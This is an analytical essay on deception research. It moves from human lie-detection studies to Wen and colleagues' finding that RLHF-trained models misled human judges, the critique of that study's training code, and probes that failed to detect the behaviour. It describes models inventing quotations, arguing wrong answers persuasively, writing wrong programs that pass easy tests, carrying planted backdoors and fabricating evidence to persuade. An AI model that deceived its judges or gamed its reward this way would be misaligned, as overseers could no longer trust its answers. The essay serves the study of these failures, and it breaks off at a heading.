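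Stiff and Miller's experiment gives the most direct evidence among the probing studies that speakers adapt, but that evidence is open to doubt. Buller and colleagues object that Stiff and Miller did not record how the speakers behaved before the probes, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It is also unclear what the doubted speakers did to seem more honest. Buller and colleagues mention fewer blinks, fewer smiles and quicker replies, but according to Levine and McCornack, none of the ten nonverbal behaviours in the study was significantly related to the type of question. The correlation of 0.14 also reflects a difference between two kinds of question, so it cannot be compared directly with the larger effects of asking questions at all.

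In *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001) compared conversation with monologue. Each speaker answered two questions truthfully and two deceptively. Thirty-two speakers answered in a normal two-way conversation, and another 32 answered without any verbal response from the listener. If feedback helps liars, those in conversation should deceive more successfully.

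Speakers who lied came across better in conversation than in monologue in some respects. When listeners rated the content and fluency of what speakers said, truthful and deceptive answers averaged 5.27 and 5.26 in conversation, but 5.03 and 4.57 in monologue. Listeners may rate someone generously after chatting with them, but trained coders also saw a difference, scoring lying speakers' involvement at 5.17 in conversation and 4.22 in monologue. Honest speakers' involvement scores differed almost as much, at 5.38 in conversation and 4.48 in monologue, so conversation may simply make people livelier whether or not they are lying.

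The evidence on detection is even weaker. Burgoon and colleagues conclude that listeners were less accurate in conversation, but the statistical interaction most relevant to this claim was not significant (p = 0.077). Speakers in conversation also reported a smaller gap between their truthful and deceptive answers, which suggests they lied less fully. This difference was not significant either, but the researchers thought it could have affected the accuracy results. They called for a test that controls how deceptive the speakers are, for example by using trained confederates.

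### Accuracy and the share of lies

Levine later challenged interpersonal deception theory on overall accuracy. He and Hee Sun Park had proposed a simple way to predict it, now known as the Park–Levine model:

accuracy = (share of truths judged correctly × proportion of truths) + (share of lies judged correctly × proportion of lies)

The share of lies judged correctly is one minus the false acceptance rate. Since most judges recognise truths better than lies, the model predicts that accuracy rises in a straight line with the proportion of truths.

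In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) tested this in live interactions. They varied the proportion of lies in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, and each time detection accuracy followed the predicted straight line. The average effect was large, at r = 0.61. It appeared whether the judges took part or only observed, and whether or not they already knew the speaker. The researchers considered the model logically incompatible with interpersonal deception theory.

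Burgoon (2015), in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, replied that the model describes accuracy without explaining it. She also argued that the experiments misunderstood what makes deception interactive and did not validly test the theories against each other, and that her own theory could explain the same pattern. In her view, other data show that judgements follow changes in how deceptive the messages are. Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, reanalysed Burgoon's own interactive data and concluded the opposite, that people are largely insensitive to whether others are lying.

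Burgoon is right that the formula explains little by itself, since it is simple arithmetic once the shares of truths and lies that judges recognise are known. The experiments add evidence that these shares stay fairly steady as the mix of truths and lies changes, but they don't explain why judges miss so many lies. To illustrate the difficulty with an invented example, suppose judges recognise 70% of truths and 40% of lies, and that liars then adapt so well that judges recognise only 30% of lies.

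| Proportion of truths | Accuracy before liars adapt | Accuracy after liars adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 67% | 66% |

Both columns form a straight line, and adaptation even makes the second one steeper, so a strong effect of the proportion of lies doesn't show whether liars adapt. Comparing participants with observers doesn't show this either, because observers see whatever adjustments the speaker makes during the conversation. Park and Levine's reanalysis is about how well judges tell lies from truths, which they could do poorly whether or not senders respond to them.

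Levine's other work shows that the questions an interviewer asks can change how accurately judges detect lies. In three of the experiments in *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014), well-chosen questions produced accuracy above 70% among both students and experienced judges. In two others, the questioning misled federal investigators but not students. A final experiment compared three sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%. Levine therefore limits the probing effect to the mere act of questioning. Asking a speaker to say more can raise trust without adding much useful information, whereas a strategic question can draw out an answer that helps the judge tell a lie from the truth.

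## Wrong answers about a story

In the study by Wen and colleagues, people judged a language model's answers about a long passage. Each judge read the model's finished argument, with the passage alongside, and had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the right answer. Unlike the interviewers in the probing experiments, the judges could not ask for more. The model had already adapted during RLHF, before the judging began.

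Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after this training, both on questions about passages and, in a parallel experiment, on programming problems. The result for passages is now in dispute because a second team checked the code and found that, during training, the model had received only the opening of each passage and the reward model had received none of the text.

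### Two options and three minutes

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its passages, many of them science-fiction stories, average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer to each question. QuALITY offers four options per question, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose an option and argue for it, but only the choice determined whether its answer was correct.

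Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They made the initial version by training it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment. They then made the RLHF version by training the initial version further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

They did this separately with two reward models. The task-specific model learned to predict people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The general model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. The general model is closer to commercial practice, because developers commonly train on broad preferences like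 these.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave each of them ten practice arguments. They dropped people who did very badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model had written, and kept 35. The results therefore come from judges already screened for gullibility. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and rated their confidence that the model was right at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, so "not sure" counted as rejection.

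Evaluators did not know which version had written an argument, and none of them saw the same question twice. Any difference between the versions should therefore come from the arguments rather than the evaluators. Most of the probing studies did not separate the two.

Of the 250 questions in the sample, both versions were right on about 100, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. Wen and colleagues reweighted the overall results to correct for this mix. They calculated false acceptance rates using only the 100 or so questions that both versions got wrong.

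### What the evaluators accepted

The table gives the results for each reward model.

| Measure | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Change in correctness | Little change | −1.8 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
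| Evaluators whose own error rate rose | 71% | 76% |

False acceptance rose by about 24 points with either reward model. Assuming one judgement per answer, the margin of error with about 100 questions is roughly 13 points in each direction, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The last row of the table is evidence that the effect did not come entirely from a few credulous people. Most evaluators did worse on the RLHF version, and a paired test of the change within each evaluator gave a p-value of 0.003 for both reward models. The evaluators did not slack off either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions.

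The figures for the general reward model are enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Approval covers the correct answers and the wrong answers that people accepted. The error rate covers the correct answers they rejected and the wrong ones they accepted. If we add the two and subtract correctness, only the accepted wrong answers remain, counted twice:

share of answers both wrong and accepted = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

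The change in this share is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points in total, so all but 0.1 points of the rise came from wrong answers. People accepted correct answers about as often as before. In signal detection terms, this is a loss of discernment, as with the less discerning of the two invented judges.

For the task-specific reward model, Wen and colleagues report only that correctness barely rose. If correctness did not change at all, the same calculation gives a 10.8-point increase in accepted wrong answers and a 4.8-point decrease in accepted correct ones.

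Evaluators had three minutes with a passage of 5,000 tokens, which would take about a quarter of an hour to read in full at an ordinary speed. They had to search for the relevant lines, with the argument in front of them as a guide. Even on the initial version they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Evaluators who were unsure about a correct answer were counted as mistaken, so the 58.5% in the table is not strictly worse than chance. Wen and colleagues did not test how more time or more skilled readers would change the result.

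After RLHF, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their pay for these questions did not depend on the confidence they stated, so they had little reason to be cautious in stating it. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence levels as true probabilities.

### How the arguments changed

One question in the study was how the Martians in a story differ from humans from Earth. The correct answer was that the Martians value material possessions more, but both versions of the model chose the other option, that they are much dirtier.

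The initial version supported this choice with supposed quotations about the Martians' guttural speech and their lack of interest in recreation. These have nothing to do with dirt, and the evaluator rejected the answer, saying that some of the evidence was nonsense and some supported the other option. The RLHF version used a quotation in which a visitor from Earth apologises for being late for a bath and "a little smelly" as evidence that *Martians* are known for their smell. It also included a line about an apartment in complete disorder. The evaluator accepted the answer and praised its "convincing evidence".

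The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but after RLHF its invented quotations were on the subject of the answer. They will satisfy a hurried reader who checks whether a quotation mentions dirt, unless the reader also checks who is speaking. Wen and colleagues found that the RLHF version was also more persuasive when it took genuine quotations out of context.

They also report that the initial version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its wrong answers, whereas the RLHF version usually stuck to its choice. The RLHF version's reasoning errors were harder to spot. In one case, it argued that because some journals let authors pay for open access, those journals must follow "green" open-access practices. The conclusion does not follow, but an evaluator found the logic reasonable and accepted it at 75% confidence, while noting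 that the argument had not defined its terms. These examples were hand-picked, with no count of how often each tactic appeared, so they cannot establish which tactic contributed most.

The format may have made matters worse by giving evaluators only one side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for AI answers. Explanations that argued only for the answer produced a very high rate of false trust, and those that gave both its merits and its faults produced the lowest. In that study, false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share depends partly on how many answers are wrong to begin with, so it cannot be compared with Wen and colleagues' false acceptance rates.

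To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues trained more models on true correctness, one for each task. For the reading questions, the model earned reward only when it chose the right option. People then judged its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than it had with the reward models.

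This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning by itself makes wrong answers more convincing. However, the comparison is limited for the reading questions because the reward depended only on the choice of answer. Nothing in training improved the arguments, and evaluators often found them unpersuasive and marked "not sure". The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if the reward also covered the argument and came from a judge who could check it. Most developers would want a reward like that, because users read the explanation as well as the answer.

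### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues' larger claim is about how the model came to mislead people. They sort earlier work by whether the researchers used innocuous rewards, training data and prompts, and by whether the outputs misled real people.

Some well-known cases pass only the first test. Developers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets for points. Nobody intended this, but anyone watching could see that something was wrong.

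In earlier experiments, researchers made models misleading on purpose. They told a model to deceive people, trained one to write vulnerable code when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, or designed rewards that led step by step to known kinds of misbehaviour. Wen and colleagues call the result intended sophistry and present their own work as the first systematic study of unintended sophistry.

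*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) gives an example of intended deception with human judges. The researchers trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that a small checking model would accept. Its mistakes were obvious at first and became subtler with training. Contractors working under a time limit still caught a fairly high share of the wrong solutions, but that share fell as training continued. Deception trained against an automated judge thus carried over to people, as Wen and colleagues propose happens in RLHF.

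The distinction may matter for detection. Anthropic researchers had built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to catch the model with the hidden trigger. It scored 99.3% at separating bad outputs from good ones, where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues adapted and strengthened the method, but on their own RLHF model it did little better than chance.

They conclude that researchers should not test detectors only on models that someone has deliberately made deceptive. The probe may have failed because the model had settled on a wrong answer without any internal sign that it was wrong. In the model with the trigger, by contrast, the activations carry some trace of the difference between normal and sabotaged code. By Burgoon's definition, a model with no internal sign that its answer is wrong is not a deceiver, even if it misleads people.

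### What the model and the reward model could read

The label "unintended" fits only if the training was ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that it was not. They wanted to extend the study with feedback from AI judges instead of people, and first reran the original code with the general reward model. As expected, the reward rose during training and correctness fell slightly.

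They also found that, after training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, some favoring A and others B. Wen and colleagues had released an initial version that, unknown to them, already answered B in 88.5% of cases. If the correct option is A as often as B, a model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time whatever it argues, so its correctness stays flat because it isn't choosing between the options.

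Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the input. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage length. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was enough to answer the question. For about 86–88% of questions, it was not. They think the model could raise its reward in those cases only by guessing and then inventing support for the guess.

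The reward model was worse off because it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the passage. It could not tell a real quotation from an invented one, and it could reward a correct answer only when that answer also sounded more plausible. The task-specific reward model also lacked the passage while it was learning from human verdicts. Chandna and colleagues think anyone seriously running RLHF would consider both faults major bugs.

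They add that the original paper does not mention these choices anywhere, which is a little too strong. An appendix lists the inputs for each stage of training, and the entry for the task-specific reward model does not include the passage. But the entries for the model itself also leave out the passage, even though that model was given the opening, so a careful reader could have taken the omission for shorthand.

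The 86–88% figure is also uncertain because Chandna and colleagues report no human check on GPT-4o's verdicts about the shortened passages. They did confirm that GPT-4o could answer more than 90% of the questions from the full passage, which shows that it understood the material. But they asked whether the shortened text settled the question "unambiguously", a strict standard, and partial clues can still help. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and two options, with no text at all, were right 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues' own model became more correct when they rewarded correctness directly. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model had some room to improve. It had much less room than the published description suggests, and a reward model without the passage did little to encourage improvement.

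The missing passage matters most when arguments use quotations. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story either, but software checked every quotation against it and marked the exact matches. The researchers told the judges to trust only those, so quotations deserved some weight. A reward model trained on those judges' verdicts could easily learn to associate quotations with approval. In Wen and colleagues' training, the reward model then scored arguments whose quotations nobody had checked.

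### Training with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the faults corrected. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 cannot process passages that long, so they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had it answer first and then justify its answer. They rewrote the reward model's prompt as well.

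The table compares the three runs. The third is an ablation, a run that removes one part of a setup to see what that part contributes.

| Run | Model | Text given to the model | Text given to the reward model | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | Llama-2-7B | Opening only | None | Fell slightly |
| Corrected setup | Llama-3.1-8B | Full passage | Full passage | Rose to about 70% |
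| Ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | Opening only | None | Stayed close to chance |

Correctness rose in the corrected run, reversing the original finding, but the post gives two sets of figures. In a note comparing the run with the original study, correctness rises from 49% before training to 72% after it, while in the appendix it rises from 36% to 70%. Chandna and colleagues do not reconcile the two starting figures. Since guessing between two options gives about 50%, a score of 36% suggests that many early responses contained no usable answer. The appendix reports that incomplete responses became more common early in training, when the model sometimes ran out of space before reaching its answer. The gain of about 23 points is the safer estimate, because some of the 34-point gain may come from the model learning to finish its responses.

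Even 49% is a surprisingly low starting point for a model that can see the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues attribute this to limited effort on the preliminary imitation stage. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from recovering an ability that Llama 3.1 already had.

The ablation kept the new model and prompts but again gave the model shortened passages and the reward model none. Comparing it with the corrected run isolates the effect of the full text, which was large. Correctness reached about 70% with the full text, but the model learned little without it.

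The other comparison, between the ablation and the original setup, is harder to interpret. Both were missing the same text, but correctness fell only in the original setup. Chandna and colleagues say that "reward hacking" had already disappeared in the ablation, and they take this as a sign that the original result was fragile. But several things had changed at once, and they lacked the computing budget to test them separately, since a single run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

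One of the changes penalises invented quotations, which had been one of the RLHF version's most effective ways of misleading people. The new prompts describe a fact checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. The reward model is told not to trust unverified quotations, and the model is told that they will lead to deductions. This penalty alone might produce a more honest model, whatever the length of the passage.

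Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking as reward rising while correctness falls. Unintended sophistry requires only that correctness lag behind approval. A training run in which reward rises while correctness stays near chance could still produce more convincing wrong answers.

It is unknown whether it did so, because Chandna and colleagues did not show any of the new arguments to people. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they point out that it had the same flaw. Their corrected model still got close to three in ten questions wrong, and a false acceptance rate would measure how often people accept those wrong answers. They reason that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. That is plausible for the model's overall behaviour, but training may still have made the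 remaining errors more persuasive.

### The reply from the original team

Chandna and colleagues published their critique alongside a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. On intent, Wen and colleagues answer that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward to simulate flawed supervision, but did not aim to mislead human evaluators. They argue that if every hackable reward counted as intentional, so would training on human preferences, which everyone agrees are imperfect. They accept that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may draw the line in different places.

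They argue that the setup is realistic because popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates long inputs, and many companies lack the computing power that leading laboratories have for training on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters with little time cannot check a long article either, and they cite Khan and colleagues' experiment as a precedent.

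The answer on intent is fair but incomplete. Nobody intended the model to invent quotations about Martians, but the paper also described its pipeline as standard and contrasted it with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. Describing the flaws as a deliberate part of the design makes the study more like those earlier ones. A reader who commented under the critique said the finding had shrunk from a claim about what RLHF does by default to a claim about what a buggy version might do.

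The answer on realism is weaker. Even a hurried rater's judgements contain some information about correctness. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, with three minutes each, did better than chance on the initial version. The reward model in the experiment had no text to check, but one trained on such judgements with the passage included could have learned something from them. The appeal to Khan and colleagues also leaves out the verified quotations, which were the main protection for judges who could not read the story.

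The argument about supervision still has some merit. People often rate answers about documents, code or research that they have not read in full, and they will be able to check a smaller share of each answer as tasks get harder. Chandna and colleagues accept this. They call the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models, and mention that models trained on user feedback have already learned to mislead. But they doubt that this experiment shows much about how common or how strong the effect is when developers train models on the judgements of hired annotators.

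### What survives

The human result holds despite the faults in the training code, which affected how the model learned to write but not how people judged its answers. The evaluators had the full passage and did not know which version of the model they were judging, yet they accepted far more wrong answers from the RLHF version. Training against a score that barely depended on the truth produced arguments that misled screened, paid readers who had taken no part in the training.

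The dispute is about how often ordinary training creates those conditions. Chandna and colleagues' evidence suggests that a model gets more reward by being right when it can find the right answer and its reward model can check it. Wen and colleagues' model mostly could not find the right answer, and its reward model could not check answers. If this reading is correct, the risk should be greatest on questions near the limit of what the model can solve or the judge can verify. This remains an inference, because neither team varied the two abilities separately.

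In two related experiments, the sender had the whole story and only the judge lacked information. Both used "consultancy", in which a single model defends an answer the researchers assign to it, which is correct half the time. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive consultants, an AI judge became less accurate, and the selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending correct ones. The software check on quotations was in place throughout, so persuasion can work against accuracy without invented evidence.

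Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained the consultant. The consultant was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the full story, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that saw only the quotations the consultant chose. They first had to retrain the judge, which had agreed with consultants 72% of the time even though the consultants were right only half the time. Training then made the consultants better at winning but did not make the judge correspondingly more accurate. When two copies of a model argued against each other, training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

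Both studies suggest that rewarding a lone advocate for persuasion does not make a judge better informed. They do less to settle the argument about ordinary training, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer has to defend it, while a model in ordinary use can choose the right one, as it increasingly did in the corrected run.

*RLHS* (2025), the closest later study with people, trained two versions of a Llama 3 model to advise shoppers. One learned from feedback given immediately after the advice, and the other from feedback given after a simulation had revealed some of the consequences. People who used the second version had better outcomes by an objective measure. This fits the view that a judge who knows more when giving feedback produces a more useful sender. However, the study compares two kinds of training and doesn't report false acceptance rates before and after training.

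Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Wen and colleagues' human study in which both the model and the reward model could read the passage. The experiment would be fairly small. Thirty-five new readers would get three minutes with each argument, using the questions that Llama 3.1 got wrong both before and after the corrected training.

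## Wrong programs that pass the judge's tests

In the programming half of the study, Wen and colleagues gave students a programming problem, a model's solution and ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct. The students could run the program on inputs they wrote themselves, while evaluators in the reading task could only search a passage for lines that supported or contradicted an argument. The students still accepted more wrong programs after the model's training than before it.

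The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles like those in programming contests. Each problem has a reference solution and a set of unit tests, 34 on average. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test.

Wen and colleagues used Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open-weight coding model. They trained the initial version to imitate reference solutions, and trained the RLHF version with PPO, the same algorithm as in the reading task.

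The researchers hired 20 evaluators, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python well, and gave each of them ten practice programs to judge. They kept ten evaluators after dropping those whose verdicts read like ChatGPT's and those who carelessly fed a program badly formatted input and then marked it wrong. The interface blocked copying, so nobody could paste the code into a chatbot.

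### A reward copied from the judges' habits

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how their evaluators worked. The evaluators relied mostly on tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program and avoiding awkward inputs such as very large numbers or long strings. To imitate this, the researchers gave a program a training reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest official tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that the most sample programs from the initial version of the model could pass.

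Wen and colleagues later checked this proxy against the evaluators' verdicts.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One evaluator's verdict and another's | 0.63 |
| Two-test reward and evaluators' verdicts | 0.59 |
| True correctness and evaluators' verdicts | 0.49 |

The two-test reward therefore predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did, and better than the truth did.

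The reward used no human ratings, so "RLHF" is a loose name for the training. It was closer to the automatic checks that developers use when they train models to code, but with a deliberately small set of tests. The model could also learn little from the reward, because the easiest tests were by definition those the initial version already passed most often, and passing the other 32 or so added nothing to a program's reward.

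### What the students accepted

Evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after.

The calculation used for the reading task also applies here. If correctness did not change, the share of programs that were both wrong and accepted rose by (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. If correctness had risen by two points, wrong programs would still account for more than 13 of the 14.3 points. The students accepted about as many correct programs as before, so they had become worse at spotting wrong programs, not more lenient.

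The statistical evidence is weaker than for reading because there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors on the RLHF version, and a paired test of the size of the change gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A cruder test that counts only the direction of each person's change gives about 0.02. An effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

Evaluators spent an average of 558 of the allowed 600 seconds on each program from the RLHF version and 540 seconds on each from the initial version, so laziness does not explain the result. They also wrote slightly more tests for the RLHF version, and those tests were more varied.

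The students' stated confidence is harder to interpret. After training, the extra mistaken acceptances came mostly at 75% confidence rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. But the pay scheme favored claiming certainty. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2. A student who was guessing could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from saying they were unsure. Students who chose 75% gave up money on average, so their caution was probably sincere.

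One weakness of this measure of correctness is that official tests can be faulty. Zhang audited the programs that had earned reward from short test suites despite being classed as wrong, and confirmed that about 48% were actually wrong (margin of error 36% to 60%). Some of the others only looked wrong because of quirks in the test suites. If APPS has similar quirks, some of the students' "false" acceptances were correct.

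Second, a program counts as "wrong" whether it fails one official test or all of them. Wen and colleagues compared the two versions on the same problems, but the RLHF version's errors may have been milder. A judge would then accept more of its wrong programs even if they were no more misleading in any other way.

### How the programs changed

Wen and colleagues read the programs alongside the evaluators' explanations and found three changes. The most direct was that wrong programs from the RLHF version often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while those from the initial version typically failed the first. The model never saw the evaluators' tests during training.

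Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and "hack" human tests. A simpler explanation is that easy tests resemble one another, so a program that handles the two easiest official inputs will probably handle the easy inputs a student thinks of. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in small models, likewise does not treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as sufficient evidence of hacking, and looks for signs such as expected values copied into the code. Under either explanation, the tests no longer help the judge separate good programs from bad.

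The RLHF version's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named blocks that programmers use to divide up a task. Their cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program that goes up with every added condition or loop, was higher. Evaluators who could not follow the logic fell back on testing, the check the model had been trained to pass.

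This change is more puzzling because the reward depended only on a program's output, so tangled code earned no more than clear code that printed the same thing. The initial model had learned its style from reference solutions written by people. Once training stopped rewarding imitation, only the usual penalty for diverging from the initial model would have preserved that style.

Third, the RLHF version made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They often began by scanning for code that might read past the end of a list. In one problem, the program must work out whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue, when tickets cost 25 rubles and customers pay with notes of 25, 50 or 100. The initial version's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that they existed. Evaluators spotted this at once and rejected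 the program, expecting it to crash.

The program would not have crashed there, because Python treats a negative position as counting back from the end of the list. The program was wrong anyway, so the shortcut produced the right verdict for a mistaken reason. The RLHF version's program did check that an earlier customer existed before looking two places back, and it passed five tests that the evaluator wrote. But it treated one 25-ruble note as enough change for a 100-ruble note. If the first customer pays with a 25 and the second with a 100, it outputs that the clerk can give change, although the clerk has only 25 rubles and owes 75.

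### Two wrong answers to one array problem

Wen and colleagues' main example shows how readability and testing interact. The program receives a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a series of queries that each name a start and an end position. For each query, it should print 1 if the whole list can be rearranged so that the numbers from the start position to the end position add up to zero, and 0 if not.

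Because the list can be rearranged, its original order doesn't matter. The stretch must have an even length, and the list must contain enough 1s to fill half of it and enough −1s to fill the other half. A correct program needs only a few lines.

The initial version sorted the list and used a helper function, "check", which returned 1 when the numbers at the two ends of a stretch added up to zero. Anyone reading the function can see that it ignores the stretch's length. In the sorted list −1, −1, 1, 1, the stretch from the first position to the third starts with −1 and ends with 1, so the program prints 1, although three such numbers cannot add up to zero.

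The RLHF version defined no helper function. Its program sorted the queries by end position, moved through the list while keeping a running total, and answered queries in a nested loop. This resembled a standard technique for adding up part of a list, but the program subtracted a single number where the technique subtracts an earlier total. It did not account for rearranging the list. It also kept an unused counter and printed its answers in the order of the sorted queries rather than the order they were asked.

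The evaluator wrote tests instead of working through this. The program passed all of them but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the initial version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

The program prints 0 for every query that reaches the end of the list, so a very small test would have exposed the error. For the list 1, −1 and a query covering both numbers, the right answer is 1, but the program prints 0. The evaluator could have found this error in ten minutes, but only by thinking of the right input.

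Wen and colleagues give the share of official tests passed for three other pairs of wrong programs.

| Problem | Initial version | RLHF version | Evaluator's tests passed by RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array queries | 58.3% | 26.8% | All |
| Fitting points to two parallel lines | 58.1% | 32.6% | All three |
| Wear on winter tyres | 34.2% | 44.7% | Three |
| Counting words in a text | 0.0% | 26.8% | Four |

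In the first two rows, the program further from correct was more convincing. In the last two, the RLHF version's program was closer to correct, so a student who found it more plausible was responding to a real improvement. Wen and colleagues chose the examples by hand, so the table cannot show which pattern was more common.

### Looking for a sign inside the model

If judges cannot trust their tests or their reading, they might look inside the model. But the probe that scored 99.3% on a model with a deliberately planted fault did little better than chance on this one, possibly because of how the probe works.

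Researchers take two short exchanges in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They record the model's activations at a middle layer for both and subtract one set from the other to get a direction. They then measure how far the activations for each new program point along that direction. The result was near chance even though Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to this method, tried many settings and reported the best score.

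They conclude that unintended sophistry can be inherently different from the planted kind. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, concludes more narrowly that a near-chance score shows that a probe failed to transfer from one task to another, and that the model might still represent its errors in some other way. This is the safer reading, since a direction derived from a question about being helpful has no obvious connection to a bug in a sorting routine.

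Detectors that learn from labelled examples of the behaviour do much better. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on about 133,000 coding attempts by the model Qwen3-8B, about 26,000 of which contained shortcuts such as deleting a failing test or hard-coding the expected output. The detector combined internal activations with simple features of the finished code and scored 0.997 on new problems, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

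That success doesn't settle the question for Wen and colleagues' model. Jiang and colleagues mostly used prompts that permitted shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt in one of their settings only 0.9% of attempts contained any. Their detector is also built to find acts that leave traces in the code, such as tampering with a test. The array program contains no such act, only a bad algorithm that happens to give correct answers on easy inputs, so a detector would have to identify the algorithm itself as wrong.

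### Cut-off problems and short programs

In their critique of the reading experiment, Chandna and colleagues also examined this one. They found that the training code limited both problem statements and the model's programs to 384 tokens, which cut off the end of about a third of the statements. They suggest that the limit on programs may have favoured dense code, since a longer solution risked being cut off and failing. The model might also have written more complicated programs to cover cases that the missing text could have mentioned.

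The first suggestion fits the loss of helper functions, which take up space. It fits the extra branches and loops less well, because they take up space too, and in the array example the RLHF version's program is the longer of the two. The second suggestion would explain the branches, but covering cases outside the two easiest tests added nothing to a program's reward.

These faults are milder than the ones in the reading experiment. The model saw most problems in full, and the reward came from running its programs, so the reward always carried some information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits accounted for most of the effect here. They did not retrain the model without the limits, so their objection is untested.

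Wen and colleagues' control run offers indirect evidence about why false acceptance rose. When they rewarded programs only for passing all the official tests, correctness rose and false acceptance increased much less than under the two-test reward. Evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This control is more informative for programming than for reading because the programming reward covered everything the evaluators judged. If the run used the same length limits, those limits alone cannot explain most of the rise in false acceptance under the two-test reward, and the small number of tests is the likelier cause.

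## A model prosecutor and a stubborn juror

No judge ever replied to Wen and colleagues' model, in training or afterwards. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models acting as prosecutors in conversation with a larger model that acted as the juror and replied to them. The researchers varied how hard the juror was to convince. Training made the prosecutors much more convincing, but it also made them invent much more evidence, especially when the juror started out doubtful.

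### Three turns to win a conviction

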